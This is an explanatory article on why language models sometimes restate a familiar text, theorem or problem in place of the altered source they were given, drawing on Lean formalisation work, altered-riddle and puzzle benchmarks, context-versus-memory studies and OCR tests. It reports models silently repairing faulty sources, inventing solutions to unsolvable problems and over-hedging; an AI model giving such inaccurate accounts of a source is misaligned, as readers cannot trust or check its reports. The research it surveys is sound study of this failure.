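# When a language model's restatement describes a different source from the one it was given

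## What a faithful restatement is and how one can go wrong

People often ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restate a source, for example by summarising a contract, translating a page of German or explaining a piece of software. The answer usually matches the source. Sometimes, though, the model writes a fluent account of a better-known text, algorithm or theorem that resembles the source. This error is hard to spot because the account is often correct about what it describes.

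The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of two such lookalikes in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The example is a two-line definition in Lean, a formal language for mathematics whose proofs a computer can check. The first line gives the name `FermatsLastTheorem`. The second line, `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

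Buzzard's formula is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s with Richard Taylor's help. The theorem concerns positive integers, as the Lean project's page about it shows, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, according to the *Natural Numbers* section of the Lean Language Reference. When a, b and c are 0 and n is 3, the formula becomes 0 + 0 ≠ 0. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, has a correct version that excludes such trivial solutions.

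Suppose someone who does not read Lean asks a model what the two lines mean, and the model answers that they state Fermat's Last Theorem: no three positive integers satisfy the equation when n is at least 3. This answer describes a different statement from the one in the file, even though it is clearly written and mathematically correct, and the name in the first line seems to confirm it.

### Faithful, true and fluent

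The *source* is the object the model has to restate, and the *rendering* is the model's copy, translation, summary or explanation of it. A rendering is *faithful* if it says what the source says. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) applies the same idea to translations of mathematics into Lean, requiring the output to express the same mathematical claim as the input.

Faithfulness does not depend on whether the source is correct. A faithful restatement of a false statement is also false, so a faithful account of Buzzard's formula has to make a claim that fails at zero. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, however good the summary is otherwise. It divides these into intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones,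 which ignore the document. The word "positive" in the Fermat answer is extrinsic because nothing in the formula supplies it, even though it makes the answer true. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the term "factual hallucination" for correct information that the source lacks, and suggests that it could even improve a summary. Such information may help a reader who wants to learn about the subject, but it hinders one who wants to know what the document contains.

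Fluency also doesn't show that a restatement is faithful. In formal languages, the rough counterpart of fluency is whether code *compiles*, which means that it is well formed and its parts fit together. Zhang and colleagues had a system built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, using search tools and feedback from Lean. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but checks by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Newer models do far better. A later review of 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that GPT-5.2 had rejected found only 4 translation errors.

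"The same claim" is harder to pin down than it sounds, because one English sentence can have several good formal versions. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose a definition that allows for this. Let N be a sentence in ordinary language, and let D be a probability distribution over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N. Draw one of these statements, G, at random from D. A formal statement F counts as ε-faithful to N when

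$$P(F \text{ and } G \text{ are provably equivalent}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon .$$

Here ε is a small allowance for disagreement, and "provably" means that each statement can be derived from the other using Lean's logic and library. The test correctly separates Buzzard's false formula from Fermat's true theorem. Taken literally, though, it accepts too much, because any two provable statements are provably equivalent. Fermat's Last Theorem would pass as a faithful version of "2 + 2 = 4". To prevent this in their own equivalence checks, Zhang and colleagues require the proof in each direction to use the statement it starts from. Even then, they treat equivalence as evidence of faithfulness, not proof.

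### Five outcomes

Suppose a source differs in one detail from a well-known object, its *familiar version*. In Buzzard's formula, the detail is that zero counts. A restatement of such a source can turn out in five ways.

| Outcome | A rendering of Buzzard's formula | Fits the formula? | Fits Fermat's theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "For whole numbers a, b, c from 0 upwards and any n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." | Yes | No |
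| Report with a correction | The same, plus: "This fails when a, b and c are all 0. The author probably meant positive integers." | Yes | No |
| Omission | "Once n is at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ." | Yes | Yes |
| Substitution | "For positive integers a, b, c and any n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." | No | Yes |
| Other error | "For whole numbers a, b, c from 0 upwards and any n ≥ 2, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." | No | No |

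Only a *substitution* describes the familiar version in place of the source. An *omission* may leave a reader with the same false belief, since most people who hear "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ" will think of Fermat. But the restatement is still compatible with the formula, and a follow-up question might bring out the missing detail. Changing the exponent to 2 is an ordinary misreading. Familiarity does not explain it, because the result matches neither the source nor the familiar version. Measuring how often models substitute requires counting these outcomes separately.

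The borders between these categories depend partly on the reader. "For all natural numbers" is a report to someone who knows that Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Some mathematicians start them at 1, and for those readers the same words leave open whether 0 is included, so the restatement is an omission.

A *silent repair* is a substitution in which the model corrects a fault in the source without saying so. In a small example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the source is a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof squares the wrong factor and uses (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. A chatbot asked to translate this proof into Lean found the right factorisation and returned a correct proof. Someone who learned only that the Lean version had passed would conclude that the original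 argument was sound.

A restatement that repairs a false source may or may not count as an error. Zhang and colleagues faced this question with four textbook statements that are false as printed. GPT-6 Astra translated them literally, while Claude Opus 5.5 repaired them, in three cases by adding a missing condition, such as that certain spaces are nonempty. GPT-5.2, acting as *judge* (a model that decides whether two texts say the same thing), rejected those three repairs and gave the literal versions full marks. On the fourth statement, it rejected the literal version and gave the repair full marks. The reviewers accepted both literal translation and repair.

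The repair is defensible because the textbook's author surely meant the true theorem, and a reader who wants to build on the result needs the version that holds. But a reader who is checking the textbook needs to see the error. A restatement that gives the printed version and then proposes a correction serves both readers, which is why the definition of silent repair depends on whether the model announces the change.

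Telling a model to follow the text closely may not stop it from silently repairing the text. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) studied a related task, in which language models applied published grading schemes that had gaps and overlaps. The models could answer "none" or "several" where a scheme gave no single grade, so choosing one grade anyway amounted to a silent repair. Telling the models to apply the text exactly as written made no difference compared with telling them to act as experienced graders, but the comparison covered only 13 defects, too few to rule out a modest effect.

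### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, which are numbers called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the network, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

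The trained model writes in small steps. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. If $z_1, \dots, z_a$ are the tokens already present, the probability that the model continues with exactly the next j tokens of some given text is

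$$\Pr(z_{a+1}, \dots, z_{a+j} \mid z_1, \dots, z_a) = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The probability of reproducing a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. At 90% per token, it is about 0.5% for fifty tokens and about 0.003% for a hundred. A model will reproduce a long passage word for word only if it assigns almost every token a probability close to 100%.

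Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this fact to find out what models retain. Using 200 books and 14 models with publicly available weights, they gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated nearly the whole book.

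A model's memory is thus very uneven. Its weights store some texts almost verbatim, but only general patterns from most. When a model restates a source that a user has pasted into its input, both that source and the weights affect the probability of every token in the restatement.

### What Lean checks

In everyday speech, "theorem" can mean a claim alone or a claim together with its proof. Lean separates the *statement*, which is the claim, from the *proof*, which is the argument that establishes it. Buzzard's false formula compiles because it is a well-formed statement, but Lean would reject any attempted proof of it.

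When Lean accepts a proof, it has verified that the proof establishes the statement in the file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* section, Lean cannot determine whether that is the statement somebody intended. The strictest procedure in the manual starts from a trusted file of statements, confirms that a submitted solution proves exactly those statements, and can run the proofs through several independently written checkers. This procedure would still miss a human mistake in the trusted file.

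Such mistakes are easy to make, because Lean gives some ordinary notation unusual meanings. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists several of these meanings in its instructions to a judge. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 5 is 0, and division by 0 gives 0. A formula copied symbol for symbol from a textbook can therefore mean something else in Lean.

Software has the same problem. Programmers can write a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must guarantee, and have a verifier prove that the code meets it. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer who wants to sort a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Restating the specification as "the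 program sorts the list" would be a substitution, because it never requires the output to contain the original items.

Translation between prose and formal language goes wrong differently in each direction. *Formalisation* goes from ordinary language into a language such as Lean. As *AIProver* (2026) points out, prose often leaves conditions unstated, such as that a set is nonempty, and a model has to supply them with no signal when it guesses wrong. *Informalisation* goes from formal language into prose. Because the source is complete and unambiguous, *AIProver* expects mostly omissions and drifting paraphrases. Buzzard's formula suggests that, even with a complete source, a model may also describe a theorem that the source resembles instead of the source itself. One precaution is to use a *blind* translator, which is not shown what the source was supposed to say, as Amster and colleagues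 do when putting specifications back into English.

### Who relies on the rendering

An expert can often do without a restatement. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the fault in his two lines. People who cannot read the source, such as the manager who commissioned the software, the patient with a translated leaflet, or the mathematician who has never learned Lean, need a restatement and are for the same reason badly placed to notice when it describes a different source.

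Length can also put experts in this position. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, had produced a complete computer-checked proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard's Xena post describes a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. The post also reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

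## Why a model may recall a familiar source instead of reading the given one

The text in a model's input usually agrees with the patterns in its weights. Most statements of a famous theorem, for example, are correct. The two conflict when someone has altered the source or when it only resembles something better known, and the model is then initially biased toward the familiar version.

### Weighing a source against expectations

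Engineers describe a similar problem as a *noisy channel*. A receiver gets a garbled message and has to work out what the sender wrote. The best guess fits the garbled signal and is also something that people often write. For a restatement, let a *reading* be a candidate for what the source says. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{source}) \propto P(\text{source} \mid \text{reading}) \times P(\text{reading}),$$

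where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(reading), the *prior*, is the probability of a reading before anyone looks at the source. P(source | reading), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing exactly these symbols if that reading is correct.

An example with invented numbers shows how the familiar version can remain more probable despite strong evidence for the given one. Suppose the true theorem is 1,000 times as common in training text as the false formula from Buzzard's post, and the symbols in the file are 50 times as probable if the file states the false formula as they are if it states the theorem. Dividing 1,000 by 50 gives odds of 20 to 1 for the theorem, a probability of about 95%. The symbols would have to favour the false formula by more than 1,000 to 1 to make it the more probable reading. A misleading name raises the odds for the theorem further. If the label `FermatsLastTheorem`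 is ten times as probable above the real theorem as above the false formula, they rise to 200 to 1.

The prior can affect a model's answer even in a task like copying, where the source completely determines the correct answer. With an exact likelihood, any reading that contradicts the source would have a likelihood of 0, and even a huge prior could not make up for that. But as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Embers of Autoregression*, a trained network only approximates the likelihood. It rarely rules out a wrong reading completely, so the prior helps to decide among the readings that remain. The less well a model has learned a task, the more the prior should count.

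McCoy and colleagues model a network's behaviour and do not claim that it actually computes a prior and a likelihood. Their formula describes the problem the network is trained to solve, and they use it to predict which errors a system will make if it solves that problem imperfectly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes their approach as *computational-level* analysis, which describes what problem a system solves without specifying how.

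### Decoding a cipher

McCoy and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding is a strict form of restating, since it requires no judgement about what the writer meant. The researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service, replaced some words to make less probable versions, and then shuffled the words in those versions to produce near-nonsense. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

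Strange sentences might simply be harder to decode, so a follow-up experiment is more informative. The researchers replaced one word in each news sentence with a similarly spelled word that was grammatical but unlikely, then encoded the result in the cipher. Both models produced the likelier original more often than the sentence they had to decode, a small-scale form of source substitution. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with otters into one to collaborate with others.

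GPT-4 also behaved as the formula predicts when the evidence was weak. Rot-10, which shifts each letter 10 places in the alphabet, is rare in online text, and GPT-4 could hardly decode it. Its answers were often recognisable sayings or quotations. For a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and a newspaper, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy.

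Both models had to answer immediately, and McCoy and colleagues note that working step by step can raise accuracy substantially. They claim only that improbable outputs are harder for a model to produce than probable ones, not impossible.

### Context against memory

Researchers have also tested models by giving them a passage that contradicts a fact from their training, then asking a question whose answer shows whether they followed the passage or their memory. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Longpre and colleagues set out a framework for such tests in 2021, and in 2023 Yu and colleagues studied how models resolve the conflict.

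If familiarity acts as a prior, models should hold on to well-known facts more than to obscure ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports this pattern in five models. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity cut the odds of following the passage by 31–40%. A Llama model followed the passage 85% of the time when its training had encoded the fact weakly, and 54% when strongly. The result applies to set-ups that prompt the model to draw on its remembered answer, for instance by having it commit to that answer before the passage appears. A source that closely resembles a famous one may also prompt the model to draw on memory, although the experiment did not test that.

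Language models contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Yu and colleagues found that some heads promote the answer in the passage and others promote the remembered answer. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict between the two answers changes slightly. Altering a single head may therefore not reliably steer a model toward either answer.

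In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) studied how a model's choice between the prompt and its memory depends on how authoritatively the prompt presents a claim. For example, they told small open models either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there was an unverified rumour that it is purple, and then asked what colour the grass is. On this and similar questions about other objects, Qwen2.5-7B gave the claimed answer 90% of the time after a confident claim and 14% of the time after a rumour.

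To trace this difference, they compared the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, for confident and tentative claims. All the claims were true, so that the passage and the model's memory agreed. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a "direction" for stated authority. When they pushed the activations for a rumour along this direction, the model followed the rumour 76% of the time, up from 14%.

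Shih and colleagues also tested whether the unedited model makes its choice this way, since a strong artificial push does not show that it does. At eight layers of the network, they took the values that occurred naturally along such directions and swapped them between matching confident and tentative prompts. The swaps reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

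The experiments did not find a general switch between reading and recalling. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for a direction learned from the material questions themselves. In tests on countries and US states, the researchers could read a claim's authority from the activations almost perfectly, yet changing this representation at any single layer hardly affected the answers. The experiments covered only one influence on very short answers in small models, and they fall far short of explaining how a large model restates a whole program or proof.

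### Familiar problems with one change

A model's tendency to recall a familiar version is easiest to measure with problems that have a checkable answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a test built from Chinese-language puzzles and school problems. Its text section has 158 pairs, each with a classic problem and a slightly changed version that needs a different solution. In one classic problem, the solver has to work out when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

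The average score of 23 models fell from 73% on the original problems to 21% on the modified ones. The models may have mistaken the changes for typos and answered the question the user seemed to intend. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a "Forced Correct" prompt, where they assured the model that the problem was correct as written and told it to follow the literal meaning.

| Score (%) | Original | Original, with prompt | Modified | Modified, with prompt |
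|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 73 | 70 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86 | 86 | 30 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 86 | 23 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82 | 44 | 21 | 32 |

The prompt raised the average on modified problems by only about 5 points, so typo correction explains little of the gap unless the models disregarded the guarantee. It also almost halved Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

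Showing a model the original problem and its solution, in addition to the prompt, helped more. Scores on the modified problems rose by an average of 12.5 points across nine leading models, but the best model, o1, still reached only 49%. Problems that the change had made unsolvable were harder still, and without extra help no model scored above 15% on them. The models usually made up a solution, which hid the flaw in the problem just as a silent repair hides the flaw in a source.

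*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, often did worse than ordinary models on competition problems and famous puzzles whose conditions had been changed. One altered puzzle included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model treated the sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Another puzzle concerned a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, whose numbers can never grow. A model changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and used the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic rabbit puzzle.

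Jang and colleagues tried to separate cases where a model missed a stated condition from cases where it registered the condition but didn't apply it. They had another model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each solution reflected the stated conditions, then measured accuracy among the solutions that passed. On the puzzles, extended reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's pass rate from 86% to 97% but lowered its accuracy among passing solutions from 74% to 38%. The effect varied between models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was about 70% either way.

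Telling a model that the problem contained no typos had a mixed effect here too. With three versions of this hint, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, with margins of error of about 7 points. On the unaltered problems, its accuracy was 75% without a hint and between 74% and 81% with one.

Some of the answers counted as errors in this study may be correct. One published sample asks for all real numbers x that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the answer key gives 3 and −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator 0, so a model that correctly answered only 3 would be marked wrong.

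RoR-Bench and the study by Jang and colleagues both test problem solving, so they are only indirect evidence about restating. A model that misreads "opposite directions" will also restate the problem wrongly, but a model that reads the phrase correctly and then applies the usual method anyway may not. The results for Qwen3-235B suggest that models often read a condition correctly and later override it, so a model that cannot solve an altered problem might still restate it accurately. This can't be relied on, because in the rabbit puzzle the model rewrote the condition itself.

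### Newer models and a test of restating

More recent models still make these errors. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the answer only requires counting the days.

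Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right, so the altered riddles are not harder in themselves. The drop varied a good deal between models and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 91% right overall. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the study does not show whether it would have helped or hurt them.

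Fascendini and colleagues also tested recall directly by giving each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more of a riddle a model had memorised, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered twin. This is what one would expect if a strong prior towards the familiar version influenced the model's answers to both.

Similar errors occur in mathematics. The Monty Hall problem is a game-show puzzle whose well-known answer is to switch doors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant for which it gives the opposite answer, but several models still recommended switching. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites problems so that the solver must find a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes return the answer to the original problem. In one case, a model correctly reached −1, wrote that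 a number of feet cannot be negative, and then gave "100-|-1|=20". The arithmetic is wrong, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Such errors were more common on older collections of problems, which are more likely to have been in the models' training data.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested restatement directly by having seven models translate proofs from prose into Lean. They changed a single number or symbol in each proof and checked whether the translation kept the change. For example, if the original proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the altered proof might go to 2x = 16 instead, and a faithful translation has to include that false step.

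Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number or symbol in 92–96% of the translations that clearly contained either the original or the altered version. ProofBridge, a much smaller model built for this task, did so in 55–61%. Gemini did well on riddles but poorly here, which suggests that a model that avoids reverting to a familiar version in one task may still do so in another.

Memory is only one possible cause, since a model that can do the arithmetic can recover 14 without ever having seen the proof. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, and a false step usually stops a proof from compiling. When the theorem was changed, Gemini also restored the original in 73–86% of cases, which Gui and colleagues take as a sign that it recalled or re-derived the original problem. The prior in the noisy-channel formula can reflect either memory of a particular text or a general expectation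 that published proofs are correct.

### When the user wants a repair

Correcting an apparent mistake is often helpful. Someone who asks for a translation of "a very beige responsibility", one of the altered sentences in the cipher experiment, probably wants "big". McCoy and colleagues accept that the tendency they found is desirable when it fixes typos. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that expecting a trick is statistically sound if almost every riddle-like question in the training data had one. They reply that the models still did not check whether the question they were given had a trick.

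Relying on familiar text is easiest to defend when the task is to infer what an author meant, because how often people write something is evidence of what they mean. When the task is to restate a document in the model's input, the popularity of a similar text should have almost no influence. Popularity can mislead even about what an author meant, since people may ask for an explanation because something in the source looks unusual.

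As with the false textbook statements, telling readers about the repair removes most of the conflict. In the invented example, a model that always gave the familiar version without comment would be wrong in about one of every 21 cases, and readers could not tell when. Gui and colleagues likewise want a translated proof to keep its errors, so that Lean can detect them.

Some researchers add an instruction such as "do not fix the original" to prevent silent repairs, but only a comparison with and without the instruction can show whether it works. The prompts from Yan and colleagues and from Jang and colleagues come closest to this comparison, and they recovered only part of the lost accuracy. They also assured the model that the problem was correct, which would not help when the source contains a real mistake. Gui and colleagues think prompts that explicitly reward keeping errors and gaps may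 make translations more faithful, but they did not test such prompts.

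## Copying, translating and summarising text

A faithful copy of a page contains exactly the characters on the page, including typos. A sentence can be translated faithfully in many ways, and summarised in even more. With each step from copying to translating to summarising, it gets harder to tell whether a model has substituted a familiar text or just chosen different words, and the evidence gets weaker.

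### Transcribing altered pages

*Optical character recognition* (OCR) programs turn an image of a page into text. Traditional ones, such as Tesseract, work character by character. Many organisations now use *vision-language models* instead. These pass the image to a language model that writes the text token by token, so the language patterns the model has learned can affect the copy. Such models often copy the typo "prbolem" as "problem", as Lee, Ak and colleagues note in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026).

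Lee and colleagues built a test called FaithC4 from 1,455 single-page documents (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). They changed about 5% of the characters in each document and made an image of the altered text, so the altered text is an exact answer key. Every character in the image is legible, so a system doesn't need to guess at missing text.

They changed words in three ways. Scrambling reorders a word's inner letters, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". A visual change swaps letters for lookalikes ("stsndord"), and a random change replaces every letter ("xkpmewqi"). The Chinese pages have no scrambled version because Chinese is written without spaces between words.

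Fifteen systems transcribed the pages: two traditional programs, five vision-language models specialised in OCR and eight general-purpose ones. Lee and colleagues simply asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text and did not warn them about typos. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. On English pages, the changes raised it by at most 0.7 percentage points for the traditional programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised models and by up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose ones. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, did as well as the traditional programs. Lee and colleagues report the same ordering in the other two languages, but the Chinese results fit it poorly. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, made slightly fewer errors on altered Chinese pages than on clean ones,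 while Tesseract, a traditional program, made slightly more.

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on altered words into four classes to separate rewriting from ordinary noise, since a higher error rate alone does not prove that a model restored the original text. A "rewritten" word matches the original, unaltered word, and only this class counts as substitution. A "close" error is within two single-character edits of the altered word, as ordinary misreadings usually are. A "moderate" error still shares at least half its characters with the altered word, and a "wrong" one resembles neither version.

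Among errors on scrambled English words, the share classed as rewritten ranged from 0.00% for Gemini-3-Flash and both traditional programs to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised model. These must be shares of errors, not of all altered words as the paper's text states, because the four classes add up to 100% and none covers words copied correctly. olmOCR misread only 4.81% of the scrambled words, so it rewrote about 2.8% of them (58.63% of 4.81%), or roughly one word per page.

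| System (all figures in %) | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restore the original | Scrambled words restored | Words misread on clean pages | Unchanged words misread on scrambled pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37 | 23.99 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00 | 27.35 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.18 |
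| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95 | 31.33 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 2.93 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81 | 58.63 | 2.8 | 0.42 | 3.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40 | 46.37 | 4.8 | 1.34 | 7.89 |

The ranking depends on the denominator. Rewrites make up a larger share of olmOCR's errors than of any other model's, but InternVL3.5-4B restores a larger share of the words in its input because it makes many more errors.

The last two columns show that errors also spread to unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B misread unaltered words on scrambled pages about seven times as often as words on clean pages, and olmOCR about nine times as often. Gemini-3-Flash's rate hardly changed. Since only about 7% of the words on a scrambled page were altered, roughly nine in ten of olmOCR's errors there were on unaltered words. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of substitution. Lee and colleagues suspect that the errors on unaltered words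 and the rewrites have a common cause, since systems that produce more of one tend to produce more of the other, but they classified errors only on the altered words.

### Looking inside one model

Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-4B on single words. They highlighted one word in yellow in each of the 500 English documents and asked the model to read it. The model gave the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9% of cases after scrambling and 6.0% after a visual change, but never after a random change, which leaves too little of the word to recognise.

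Short words were the most vulnerable. The model restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven and none of the longer ones. These percentages are shares of words, unlike olmOCR's 58.63%, and they come from small samples. The highest, 10%, is 7 out of 70 six-letter words.

The researchers then compared the model's activations just before it answered with its activations when the same word was unaltered. The two were almost identical in the first third of the network and diverged after that. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the last layer's activations had changed least. In some early and late layers, the model also directed more attention to the word when it was altered. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the change but does not act on it, and that it rewrites a word when its internal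 representation stays close to the original.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so a model that is about to write "problem" should have similar activations there whatever the cause. The explanation also doesn't account for why the model restored slightly more words after visual changes than after scrambling, even though visual changes moved the activations further. Swapping activations between prompts, as Shih and colleagues did in their work on stated authority, would be a more direct test.

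FaithC4 also tests the effect of adding a warning that the page might contain typos or scrambled words, with an instruction to transcribe everything exactly as it appears. In two small Qwen models, this removed about 30–50% of the extra errors caused by the changes to the pages. It also made the models less accurate on clean pages, where Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. The comparison counted all errors together, so it does not show how many rewrites the instruction prevented. Switching on extended reasoning made little further difference, and neither model wrote out any real reasoning for this task.

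Increasing model size did not solve the problem either. In two Qwen families, larger versions generally read clean pages better, but the 2-billion-parameter versions handled the changes best, and the effect persisted at 27 and 30 billion parameters.

### Text with nothing familiar to restore

Some tests remove almost everything recognisable from the text. They show how much a system depends on language, but not whether it would restore a familiar version of the text, because no such version exists.

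DeepSeek-OCR compresses the image of a page into a small number of visual tokens, and a language model reconstructs the text from them. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues asked how much of the system's accuracy comes from the image and how much from the language model's guesses. They used 112 English pages and three compression settings, from Tiny, which compresses the image most, to Base, which compresses it least. In one test they replaced key words with absurd ones that looked similar. In others they swapped two letters, or shuffled all the letters, in 10% of the words. The hardest pages consisted entirely of random letter strings.

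| Precision (%) | Normal text | Absurd words | Two letters swapped | Letters shuffled | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 19.8 |
| Small | 95.2 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 42.1 |
| Base | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 61.7 |

The pattern fits the noisy-channel account, in which the model's output depends more on what text is likely when the model gets less information from the page. The individual errors are more mixed. DeepSeek-OCR wrote "has already" where the page had "has ayreadl", which is a substitution. It wrote "expected" for "eepetadr", a scrambling of "repeated", and "Square" on a page where "Squeaker" had replaced "Speaker". These last two outputs match neither the altered page nor the original, so they are other errors, even if the likelihood of certain words in English contributed to them.

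Like DeepSeek-OCR, the much larger general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL 72B was far less accurate on random strings, falling from 98.7% to 56.8%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. Liang and colleagues infer that most of DeepSeek-OCR's reported accuracy at high compression comes from guessing. That inference is stronger for Tiny than for Base, which still read more than 60% of the random text correctly.

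The same weakness matters in ordinary paperwork. Lee and colleagues had systems find product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, in 150 real documents. They compared vision-language models that read the images directly with two-step systems, in which an OCR program transcribed the page and a language model then searched the text. The median score, which penalises both missed and false codes, was 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for direct reading.

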